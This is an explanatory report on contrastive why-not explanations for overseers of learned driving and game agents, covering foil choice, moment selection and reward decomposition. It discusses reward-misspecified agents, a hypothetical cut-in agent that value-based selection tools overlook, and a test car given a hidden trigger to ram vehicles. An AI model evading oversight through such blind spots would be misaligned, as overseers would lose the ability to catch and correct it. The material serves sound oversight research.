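# Contrastive why-not explanations for overseeing learned agents

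## Why-not questions, learned agents and what an overseer needs to know

A why-not question asks why an agent did one thing rather than another that the questioner had in mind. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable, studies these questions because many agents now learn their behaviour by trial and error and follow rules that nobody wrote down. A contrastive explanation answers a why-not question by saying why the agent took one action rather than the other, leaving out what the two have in common.

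Suppose a learned agent is driving a car on a motorway and the vehicle ahead slows down. The overseer, whose job is to watch the agent and step in when necessary, expects the car to brake. Instead, it moves into the left lane and overtakes without incident. The manoeuvre may have been good driving, or it may be an early sign of a habit that will later cause a crash. So the overseer asks why the agent changed lane rather than braking.

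### How the agent comes to choose

The agent learned through reinforcement learning. It tried actions, received a score after each one, and adjusted its behaviour to earn a higher total. *Highway*, the Farama Foundation's simulator for training such agents, provides a concrete example of each part of this process.

The *state* is the information on which the agent acts. In the simulator, it is a table with one row per nearby vehicle. According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that also runs this simulator, each row holds five numbers: whether a vehicle is present, and its position and speed both along and across the road. None of them records whether the vehicle is a lorry or a hatchback. If the overseer expected the agent to brake because the vehicle ahead was a lorry, a true answer about this agent cannot give the lorry as a reason for what it did.

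The *action* is what the agent does next. The Farama Foundation lists five: lane left, idle, lane right, faster and slower. The agent picks one every second. The closest to braking is "slower", which lowers the target speed of the car's cruise control.

The *reward* is the score, which the simulator raises for speed and for keeping to the right, and lowers for collisions. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action. In most current agents it is a neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for an action from its many numerical weights.

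An agent that cared only about the next second's reward would drive terribly, so the quantity it tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained a driving agent with γ = 0.98 and five decisions a second. A reward ten seconds later is 50 decisions later, so it counts for 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, of an immediate one. At γ = 0.9 it would count for about half of one per cent, and a crash that far ahead would have almost no effect on the agent's choices.

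The *Q-value* of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Q-learning, a standard method that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

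The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward r the agent received with the highest Q-value available in the new state s′. The learning rate α sets how much of this gap the agent closes in each update. After enough driving, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

One answer is that the car changed lane because Q(s, lane left) was higher than Q(s, slower). This is true but nearly useless, since it would be equally true of a brilliant driver and a reckless one. It also probably compares the lane change with the wrong alternative. Q(s, slower) is the value of slowing for one second and then following the policy, which may well mean changing lane a second later. The overseer probably meant "brake and stay behind", which has a different value.

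### Fact and foil

The philosopher Peter Lipton called the thing that happened the *fact* and the thing that did not happen the *foil*. Here the fact is the lane change and the foil is braking. His 1990 paper *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its causes, but every event has far too many causes to give them all. The car changed lane because the left lane was clear, but also because its engine was running and because somebody had built the motorway.

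The foil narrows the list of causes to cite. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. A drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, but not why India had a famine when other countries with a drought did not. The government's failure to stock food might explain that. The famine is the same in both questions, but the foil differs. Lipton proposes that a good answer names a cause of the fact, one with no counterpart in the history of the foil.

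Psychologists reached much the same view. Hilton (1991) writes in *A conversational model of causal explanation* that every why-question has an implicit "rather than", and that whatever the fact shares with the foil drops into the background. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the argument to AI after surveying more than 250 social science publications. He adds that the foil is usually what the questioner expected to see, because people ask why when something surprises them. One of his examples shows that a true answer can fail to explain the contrast the questioner has in mind. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

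The motorway case has the same structure. The four foils below are for one lane change, each with the kind of answer that would fit if the stated facts about the road were true.

| Why did the car move left rather than … | An answer that fits |
|---|---|
| … brake? | The left lane was clear, and overtaking kept the speed up. |
| … carry on as before? | The vehicle ahead was slowing and the gap was closing. |
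| … move right? | Another car was alongside on the right. |
| … move left three seconds earlier? | A faster car was still passing on the left. |

If the second answer were given to the first question, the overseer would learn nothing, because a closing gap is just as good a reason to brake. The reason answers cannot be swapped between foils also matters for a philosophical dispute. Some philosophers have held that a contrastive question needs no special treatment, because one can explain the fact and then point out that it ruled out the foil. This is always possible, and always trivial, for an agent that can take only one action at a time. Lipton objects that the same explanation would then work for every incompatible foil, which it plainly does not.

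Foils need not be other actions. Miller reports a scheme by the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber that also covers contrasts between objects (why did this version of the agent change lane when last month's version braked?) and between times (why did it change lane today when it braked at the same spot yesterday?). Someone checking an update would naturally ask both questions. Van Bouwel and Weber also disagree with the general thesis that every why-question has a foil. They think some come from plain curiosity about how something fits into the world. An overseer surprised by a lane change has a foil, but an auditor examining a new agent without expectations may not. A tool that answers only contrastive questions will serve that auditor badly.

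When a question has a foil, the foil saves work for both the questioner and the explainer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which covers agents programmed with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, uses the foil to filter the full explanation. Miller points out that naming a foil also shows which part of the system the person has not understood. How an overseer or a tool should choose the foil is a separate problem.

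### Two readings of the same question

Even when the foil is settled, "why didn't it brake?" can mean two things. The overseer may want to know the *counterfactual outcome*, which is what would have happened had the agent braked. For example, the car would have sat behind the slow vehicle for twenty seconds, or the driver behind would have run into it. Or the overseer may want to know a *counterfactual state* in which the agent would brake, such as one with a car in the left lane less than fifteen metres back.

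Researchers use the word "counterfactual" both for what would have happened if the agent had acted differently and for what change in the input would have changed its decision, which causes a good deal of confusion. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, list "What if I had acted differently?" and "what if the state were different?" as separate questions for a robot to answer. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use the first meaning. Their program searches for the undesirable event that would have followed if the agent had acted otherwise. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the usual definition for classifiers, which is based on how the input must change for the decision to change. They argue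 that this definition needs to be changed for agents, whose choices also depend on goals and plans.

The two kinds of answer go wrong in different ways. An answer that cites an outcome can correctly describe what would have happened on the road without explaining the agent's choice. The car behind may well have hit the braking car, even if the policy took no account of the car behind. Miller distinguishes explaining how a decision came about from *justifying* it by showing that it was good, and an answer that cites an outcome can easily become a justification. Merhout and Inclezan largely avoid this problem because their agent plans by adding up explicit penalties, and the program looks for those same penalties. With a neural network, there is no guarantee that the outcome cited played any part in the choice, so the explanation may lack *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation correctly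 describes what determined the agent's choice.

Counterfactual states are vague. Lipton observes that "what would have been different earlier, had this not happened?" is a much looser question than "what would have followed?", because many different pasts lead to the same result. The car might have braked if the left lane had been occupied, if the reward for speed had been lower, or if its training history had been different. *D'BEAST* answers in terms of training history. Near a junction, Irfan and colleagues' agent steered left and braked rather than driving straight on under power, because in training episode 435 it had driven straight on from the same state and left the road. Removing that one experience from the log and replaying the training made the agent go straight on. When only the experience's penalty was removed, the agent still braked, but its preference shrank from 6.14 to 0.48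 in Q-value. Across 47 decisions of this kind, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the agent choose the foil in 46. The results are exact because this agent stored its Q-values in a lookup table. For a neural network, researchers mostly have to estimate such effects.

The overseer needs to know outcomes to judge whether the lane change was wise. A counterfactual state is often more useful for predicting what the agent will do tomorrow in other traffic. It is reassuring to learn that the agent would have braked if a car had been fifteen metres back on the left. If it would have braked only for a car two metres back, the overseer has a reason to take it off the road.

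### What the overseer has to decide

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening to reduce harm. It distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. For the motorway agent, the four oversight decisions are to approve the policy for use, to reject it, to repair a rejected policy, and to override the policy from the car or a control room while it drives.

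The need for contrast is clearest when something has to be repaired. Lipton imagines a car that belches black smoke and an owner who receives a complete list of the causes. Many of those causes also make the engine run at all, so removing one may only stop the car. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking *rather than running normally*.

The right repair also depends on what kind of bad policy the overseer has found. A *misaligned* policy competently pursues something other than what its designers wanted. An *unsafe* policy causes unacceptable harm in some situations, for whatever reason. An *incompetent* policy pursues the right thing badly. These categories overlap. The simulator's default reward has no term for forcing another driver to brake hard, so an agent that cuts in sharply to keep its speed up scores well but is misaligned with what most people want from a car. If cutting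 in leads to crashes, the agent is also unsafe. An agent with a faultless reward may be unsafe without being misaligned if it has never encountered a stationary vehicle, and an agent that always stays behind slow vehicles is incompetent but harmless.

Misalignment of this sort is easy to produce by accident. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions for driving agents. For nine of them, they could compare a drive that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher score. None of the nine required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk teenager, though one came from a racing game, where that standard is unfair. More training does not help such an agent, since it only gets better at collecting the wrong reward. From outside, a misaligned agent can look identical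 to an incompetent one. Knox and colleagues complain that most of the papers they studied closely for reward shaping, the practice of rewarding agents for hints of good driving, did not report how much reward the trained agents earned, so readers could not tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that penalized them too little. A good answer to "why didn't it brake?" might tell an overseer which was the cause.

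### A test for explanations

A why-not explanation helps oversight if it makes a person more likely to catch a bad policy, without leading them to reject good policies or trust bad ones. This standard is stricter than whether people like the explanation or feel they understand it, and it can conflict with other aims, such as winning a user's trust. Miller allows that a convincing explanation may sometimes matter more for that aim than the true cause, but putting persuasion ahead of the true cause would be a failure in oversight.

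Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's task as signal detection. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two situations from their caution in responding. The usual measure of this ability is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of bad policies the person rejects, F is the share of good policies they reject, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Simple accuracy does not separate ability from caution, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 policies, 20 of which are bad.

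| Condition | Bad rejected (of 20) | Good rejected (of 80) | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10 | 8 | 82% | 1.28 |
| Reassuring explanation | 4 | 2 | 82% | 1.12 |
| Alarming explanation | 16 | 32 | 64% | 1.09 |
| Informative explanation | 16 | 8 | 88% | 2.12 |

With the reassuring explanation, reviewers approve six more bad policies, but their overall accuracy does not change. With the alarming explanation, they catch as many bad policies as with the informative one but reject 32 good ones. The alarming and informative explanations would therefore look equally effective in a study that used only flawed agents. Where a missed fault can kill, a reviewer may well prefer to err towards rejection, but an instruction to be stricter would achieve that without any explanation.

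## Choosing the alternative and the moment to ask about

In an hour on the simulated motorway, the agent makes 3,600 decisions and passes over four other actions each time. That gives an overseer 14,400 possible why-not questions, and nobody will read that many answers. The overseer or the tool has to pick a few moments and a foil for each. If they pick badly, the overseer can miss the fault even if every answer is true.

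### What to compare the action with

When the tool picks the foil, it often takes the agent's second-best action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, make this the default in COViz, a tool that plays what the agent did alongside what would have followed from the foil. They assume that the second-best action is the most likely alternative and often the most informative one for non-experts. Finding it takes little computation, since a Q-learning agent already ranks its actions. It also lets the overseer see what the agent nearly did, and so what it may do when the traffic is slightly different. But if the second-best action to "lane left" is "faster", the explanation compares two ways of not braking, and an overseer who expected the car to brake doesn't learn why it didn't.

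COViz can also use the worst action, which shows what the agent most avoids. This is usually something like steering into the car alongside, which good and bad drivers both avoid, so it seldom helps to tell them apart. A surprising worst action is more informative. If the agent puts its lowest value on slowing down as it approaches a queue, something is wrong with the reward or the training. For agents that play Space Invaders, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) uses as the foil the action that would need the largest change in the network's internal representation of the game.

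An overseer who names the foil gets an answer to their question, provided the tool understands which foil they mean. *TalkToAgent* (2025), which puts a language model between the user and the agent, points out that people ask about "aggressive" or "conservative" control without giving numbers, so the model has to supply them. If it guesses wrong, the overseer gets a correct answer about a foil they didn't mean. People also leave the foil out altogether. For agents with explicit goals and plans, *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* answers for every valid foil and pools the reasons. A foil is valid only if the agent's program contained a choice point that could lead to either action. A neural network has no such choice points, so a tool that pooled answers for the motorway agent would have to include all four alternatives, losing much of the brevity that a foil is meant to provide.

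"Brake and stay behind" is an alternative policy, since it covers many decisions. *TalkToAgent* lets the user describe a policy in words, such as a controller that only switches between two settings. A language model then writes the policy as code, and the tool runs it in a simulator. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) also allows any policy as the alternative, and lists only the consequences that the agent's policy and the alternative do not share.

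The foil can also be an earlier version of the agent. *I Don't Think So* (2021) compares two agents by collecting clips around the states where they disagree. *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations* (2022) groups such states into regions with readable descriptions, then compares the expected outcomes. An overseer approving an update then doesn't have to review behavior that stayed the same, but the comparison won't show faults that both versions share.

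### Describing a policy by its differences

Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested and found no support for the idea that an overseer who already knows one policy well can learn a new one more easily by learning how it differs than by starting from scratch.

Their participants predicted the moves of an agent in a 20-by-20 maze. The agents followed randomly generated rules and had not been trained, so a small decision tree could fit each policy with at least 99 per cent accuracy. A complete tree showed an action at the end of every branch, while a contrastive tree showed one only where the agent differed from a character called Alice, and "same as Alice" everywhere else. Participants first had to memorise Alice's policy, which was to go up if the vertical position was below 10, go down otherwise, and stay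 put if the way was blocked.

Of 87 people recruited online, 36 failed the practice questions twice. The remaining 51 each answered one question with each kind of tree in four combinations of size. Small trees had four or five end points and large ones had nine or ten.

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference (p = 0.052) |
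| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete (p = 0.004) |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete (p < 0.01) |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference (p = 0.68) |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. Participants also rated the complete tree as easier whenever it was small. So the contrastive tree did worse than the complete tree or about as well when the two were the same size, and only as well when it was about half the size.

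The likely reason is the extra work of applying the contrast. With a complete tree, the participant follows the branches and reads off "right". With a contrastive tree, the same search may end at "same as Alice", and the participant then has to recall Alice's rule, check the vertical position and check for an obstacle before answering. Halfway through, 98 per cent of participants answered a test question about Alice's rule correctly, so forgetting was not the problem. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that holding the rule in mind takes effort, but they say the results do not settle the cause. They designed half the questions to end at "same as Alice" and half at a plain action, so comparing response times between the halves would show how much of the delay comes from applying her rule.

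The participants had known Alice for a few minutes. An overseer who uses their own driving as the foil has known it for years and may find the comparison much easier. An overseer comparing an update with last month's version is closer to the position of the maze study's participants, and probably worse off, because last month's version can't be described in three short sentences. The study also measured how quickly people predicted an agent's behavior from a description of its whole policy, not whether they caught a bad agent or whether a contrast helps with a question about a single action. Narayanan and colleagues think contrastive descriptions may still work better when the complete description is too large to take in, as is usual with a neural network.

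### Picking the moments

One way to pick moments is by the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. With five equally likely actions, the entropy H is 1.61. With 96 per cent on one action and 1 per cent on each of the others, it is 0.22. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical when its entropy is low, meaning that the agent strongly prefers a few actions. This works best for agents trained to act randomly when the choice makes little difference. Many other agents are nearly certain in every state, so all their states would count as critical.

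Researchers differ on whether to select states with high or low entropy. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes its score as negative entropy but gives the formula above, and it selects states with high scores. Taken literally, this method picks the moments when the agent is least decided. These moments are also worth asking about, because the foil nearly happened and may well happen next time. But an overseer should know whether a tool is showing moments when the agent was decided or undecided.

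Another approach is to choose moments with a large gap between Q-values. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, subtract the lowest Q-value in a state from the highest. Huang and colleagues subtract the average, and *I Don't Think So* subtracts the second highest. These formulas can give very different results. Suppose the five actions have Q-values of 10, 9.8, 9.5, 9 and 2, and the last action causes a crash. The gap is 8 by the first formula, 1.94 by the second and 0.2 by the third. The first formula ranks the moment highly because one action would be terrible, even if no sensible driver would consider it, while the third ranks it low because the second-best action is nearly as good as the best. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when there are many actions, since the agent would never consider the worst one.

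Even so, gap-based selection helps people recognise a less competent agent. Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose between Pac-Man agents after watching five clips of each. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with random ones, and 3.1 times as high in a second experiment with 48 people. Participants in the second experiment were no more confident with the HIGHLIGHTS clips. Huang and colleagues showed 60 people two driving policies and then asked when they would take control. People who had seen ten critical states, which the researchers had grouped to ensure variety, took over significantly more often from the worse policy. Those who had watched a minute of ordinary driving or a random set of states did not.

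A tool can show an agent's typical behaviour by sampling moments at random from recorded drives, which favours the situations the agent visits most often. However, this can miss the decisions that matter. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) gives the example of CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the important decisions come when it is about to fall.

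COViz uses *last-state importance*, which *I Don't Think So* introduced for comparing two agents:

I(s) = |V(x) − V(y)|

V is the return the agent expects from a state onwards, x is the state it reaches k steps after the action it chose (the fact), and y is the state it reaches k steps after the alternative (the foil). In the studies, k was 7. Amitai and colleagues had first chosen moments by the gaps between Q-values, but at those moments an agent forced to take the foil for one step returned to its original path, so the two clips looked almost identical.

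They also repeated their main study with moments chosen by frequency. Participants had to judge which of two things an agent valued more, such as high speed or changing lanes. At informative moments, every type of explanation helped, with no significant difference between them. At less informative moments, people who saw only the two outcomes, or only a breakdown of the agent's expected reward, did worse than chance. Only those who saw both still did better than chance. Asking at a less informative moment may therefore leave an overseer worse informed than not asking at all.

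As used in these studies, all these methods also choose among places the agent has already been. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in one room of a four-room maze and asked people to predict its behaviour in another, where the agent usually failed. Participants chose between three videos, so guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Those who had seen the lowest-entropy moments from training were right 15 per cent of the time, and those who had seen random moments 4 per cent. Clips that started from places all over the maze raised this to 36 per cent, which is barely better than guessing, but these participants were not misled. Each group had only ten people, and the choice of clips made no significant difference on a second task, predicting whether the agent would succeed.

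### Harm that the agent does not value

In the Pac-Man and driving studies, the worse agent had trained on the same reward for less time. A misaligned agent poses a different problem, because the tool ranks moments by values that are wrong. The following argument is theoretical, and its numbers are invented.

The motorway agent from earlier cuts in sharply because its reward ignores the drivers behind. The overseer would subtract 6 from the value of any manoeuvre that forces another driver to brake hard. The tool can show two clips and ranks four moments by last-state importance.

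| What the agent did, and the foil | Agent's value after fact | Agent's value after foil | Agent's gap | Overseer's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went round a stationary lorry rather than carrying on | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Overtook a slow van rather than staying behind it | 9.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sped up on an empty road rather than holding its speed | 9.0 | 8.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cut in and forced a car to brake hard, rather than waiting | 9.0 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

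The overseer sees the lorry and the van, both handled well. The cut-in comes last, though they would have ranked it second. In general, D is the part of the difference between outcomes that the agent values, and H is the part it does not. The overseer cares about |D + H|, but the tool ranks by |D|, so a moment with a large H appears only if something the agent values is also at stake.

Low entropy and Q-value gaps have the same weakness, because they also reflect the agent's own preferences. The newer score in *Know your Trajectory* (2025) has it too. That score adds a measure of closeness to the goal, but its most successful version calculates closeness from the agent's values. Choosing high-entropy moments might select the cut-in, because the agent is nearly indifferent there, but it would also select every trivial choice on an empty road. An agent that sought collisions would be easier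 to catch, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. A moment when the agent stands to gain from a crash scores as highly as one when it stands to lose.

Amir and Amir recognise part of this problem, noting that a poorly performing agent may not identify the states that people would consider important. They propose combining the values of several agents. That should help with an undertrained agent, but agents trained on the same faulty reward would all miss the same harm.

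### Finding what the ranking leaves out

Overseers may not notice when a whole type of situation is missing from the clips. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed 72 people different sets of critical states from the game Pong. One set left out the situations in which the paddle had to move up at once to reach the ball. People who saw this set did not rate the policy as significantly less trustworthy than did people who saw the full set. They were somewhat more inclined to take control, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11). Trust did fall sharply when a set showed the paddle making a wrong move.

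Random sampling does not depend on the agent's values, so it will eventually show the cut-in. If the agent cuts in once every 500 decisions, five random clips of 40 decisions each, the number and length HIGHLIGHTS used, have about a one in three chance of including it. For a 95 per cent chance, the overseer would have to watch about 1,500 decisions, or 25 minutes of driving. It makes sense to mix random clips with clips chosen in other ways. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, found that people needed clips chosen by a variety of criteria to judge an agent's strengths and limitations correctly.

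The overseer can also supply the standard. *Ranking Policy Decisions* needs no Q-values. It replaces some of the agent's decisions with a default action, checks whether the run still succeeds, and ranks decisions by how much success depends on them. If the overseer's definition of success ruled out forcing others to brake, the cut-in should rank at the bottom because it makes success less likely. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) goes further and takes the human's reward function as the ground truth. It looks for the smallest set of test questions that keeps wrongly passed and wrongly failed agents below chosen limits. Both approaches work only as well as the overseer can specify what matters, and the designers of the reward got that specification wrong.

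In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) let the overseer search for moments instead. Their tool for the motorway simulator has menus for requests such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4", and it retrieves matching clips even if the agent places little value on what happens in them. To test it, they built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students, eight assigned to the search tool and five to HIGHLIGHTS, were told about the collisions and had to find the trigger. After two example clips, two of the eight search users and four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the right trigger among their guesses. After using the tools, four of the search users and one of the HIGHLIGHTS users chose it as their final answer. The other three HIGHLIGHTS users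 who had guessed correctly switched to a vaguer answer, and several complained that they could not call up the clips they needed to check their ideas.

Thirteen people are too few to establish much, and these students already knew what kind of fault to look for. The menus also limit what users can search for. In an earlier test of the tool with 40 people, participants asked for ways to specify speed and distance from other cars, which it lacked. Without an entry for "the car behind brakes hard", an overseer who suspected the cut-in would have to look through all the lane changes to find it.

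## Answering with a breakdown of expected reward

An overseer who has chosen a moment and a foil needs to know more than that the lane change had the higher Q-value. A Q-value combines all the parts of the reward, so it can't show whether the car moved left to keep up its speed or to avoid a crash. *Reward decomposition* keeps those parts separate during training, so the agent learns a Q-value for each.

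### From one number to several bars

The method works whenever the reward is a sum of components, such as one for speed and one for collisions:

R(s, a) = Σ Rᵢ(s, a)

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the Q-value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the Q-value for reward component i alone. Every Qᵢ has to be calculated for the same policy, because otherwise the values would reflect different future behavior.

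Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned this into a contrastive explanation. Their *reward difference explanation* subtracts the foil's Q-values from the fact's, component by component:

Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s, fact) − Qᵢ(s, foil)

A tool can draw the result as a bar chart, with positive bars favouring the fact and negative bars favouring the foil. For the motorway agent, with invented components and numbers, it might look like this:

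| Component | Lane change minus braking |
|---|---|
| Speed | +7 |
| Lane position | +3 |
| Comfort | +1 |
| Collisions | −6 |
| Traffic rules | −2 |
| Total | +3 |

Five bars are easy to read, but some agents have many more. OpenAI's agent for the video game Dota 2 had a reward that added up over ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth. For such cases Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*, which keeps only the reasons that decide the matter. It takes four steps:

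1. Add up the disadvantages of the fact. Here d = 6 + 2 = 8.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages that outweighs d, starting with the largest. Speed gives 7, which is too little. Speed and lane position give 10, which is enough, so these are the critical positive reasons. Comfort drops out.
3. Take away the smallest of the critical positive reasons. The remainder, v = 10 − 3 = 7, is the *just-insufficient advantage*.
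4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds v. Collisions give 6, which is too little. Collisions and traffic rules give 8, so these are the critical negative reasons.

The last two steps show why the fact needed both of its critical advantages. In words, the car changed lane for speed and lane position, despite a higher expected penalty from collisions and broken rules.

The idea of a smallest sufficient set comes from *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), which describes a system that recommended courses to computer science students. The system listed just enough expected rewards to prove that its recommendation was the best available, even if every reward it left out took its lowest possible value. Juozapaitis and colleagues replace this worst-case assumption with the disadvantages the agent predicted, which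 shortens the explanation and shows those disadvantages to the user. Khan's system explained why it recommended a course, but students kept asking why that course was better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues added a comparison. Students at first disagreed with 26 of 111 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of them. This measures persuasion, and Khan and colleagues did not test whether students could spot a bad recommendation.

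### What should alarm the overseer

The collision bar is alarming because it shows that the agent itself estimates changing lane to be more dangerous than braking, and that the gain in speed helps to outweigh the danger. The extra risk implied by the bar depends on the penalty for a crash. If crashes come soon enough for discounting to make little difference, a bar of −6 means about ten extra crashes per hundred such manoeuvres when the penalty is 60 points, and about one when it is 600. An overseer who sees the bar without the penalty can't tell these cases apart.

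The bars also suggest a possible fix. Raising the weight on collisions by half turns −6 into −9, which cancels the lane change's lead of 3, and any larger increase makes braking the better action. This holds only if the car keeps driving as before. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to agents with continuous actions, such as steering angles. It cautions that the components describe the current policy and can't predict what the agent would do after retraining with new weights.

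The shortened explanation can hide something the overseer cares about. Suppose the speed bar were +9 rather than +7. Speed alone would then outweigh all the disadvantages, v would be zero, and the largest disadvantage would be enough to exceed it. The explanation would become "speed, despite collisions", which doesn't mention traffic rules, even though the car would break the same ones as before. If broken rules are grounds for rejecting the agent, the overseer should read the full chart.

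### How the agent learned decides what the bars mean

The bars are only as good as the component Q-values behind them, and these depend on how the agent learned. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules, all of which apply an update like Q-learning's to each component separately:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′, a′)]

They differ only in a′, the action the update assumes will come next. Suppose the car has just changed lane and has these current estimates for its next move (the numbers are again invented).

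| Next action | Speed | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Slow down | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Swerve | 7 | −40 | −33 |

The three rules then pass back different values:

| Rule | Assumed next action | Speed | Collisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | Each component's own best | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| drSARSA | Whatever the learning agent does next (random 10% of the time) | 9.7 | −6.0 | 3.7 |
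| drQ | The best overall | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The hybrid reward architecture (**HRA**) uses a network with shared lower layers and one output, or *head*, per component. Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues designed it to speed up learning, and their agent played the video game Ms. Pac-Man at an above-human level (*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, 2017). But in the example, the speed estimate depends on the car keeping going and the collision estimate depends on it slowing down. The car can't do both, so it can't achieve the total of 10. Van Seijen and colleagues say that acting on such totals generally doesn't give the best policy.

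Adding up the components' values can produce a terrible policy. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent next to a wall, with three pieces of fruit two steps away in different directions. Walking towards one piece takes the agent further from the other two. Each component scores a move as if the agent will then head straight for that component's fruit, so bumping into the wall seems to delay each fruit by only one move. With γ = 0.9, bumping into the wall scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43 and walking towards a fruit scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ = 2.36, so the agent walks into the wall forever.

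For a reward component that is never positive, such as collisions, even a perfectly trained HRA head can understate the expected penalty, though it won't overstate it. The head predicts the penalty the car would incur if it aimed only to avoid collisions from the next step on. The car has other aims too, so its true expected penalty is at least as large. A small collision bar from an HRA agent is therefore poor evidence that it drives safely. The estimated difference between two actions can be wrong in either direction.

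**drSARSA** updates towards the action that the agent takes while learning. Russell and Zimdars (2003) showed in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that components trained this way lead to a globally optimal policy, while components that each learn towards their own best action do not. This method causes a problem for explanation because the agent sometimes acts at random while learning. In the example, the car swerves at random one time in thirty, which makes the collision estimate worse even though the car won't do this after training. Exploring less would not solve the problem, because the foil is an action that the agent rejects, and the agent can learn the value of a rejected action only by trying it.

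**drQ**, decomposed-reward Q-learning, first finds the action with the highest total and then updates every component towards the value of that action. Laroche and colleagues had shown that the total converges to the right answer under such a rule, provided every component has access to the full state. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component also converges to its true value under the optimal policy. The usual proof for Q-learning requires every round of updates to bring the estimates closer to the right answer. Early rounds of drQ's training may not do this, but Juozapaitis and colleagues show that later rounds do, after a finite number of updates. Of the three rules, only drQ has this guarantee. The guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state and to store its values in a table. If the agent uses a neural network instead of a table, the overseer has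 to check the estimates by experiment.

### Imagined gold and impossible penalties

Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with each of the three rules in two environments. The first, Cliffworld, is a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasure chests. Reaching a chest, a cliff or the monster ends the episode. The drQ and drSARSA agents learned to walk round the cliffs to the better chest, and their component estimates were almost exactly right. These agents used a linear network with one input per cell, which amounts to a table, so the result is little evidence about large networks. The HRA agent reached the cell just below the chest, turned right into a wall, and stayed there until time ran out.

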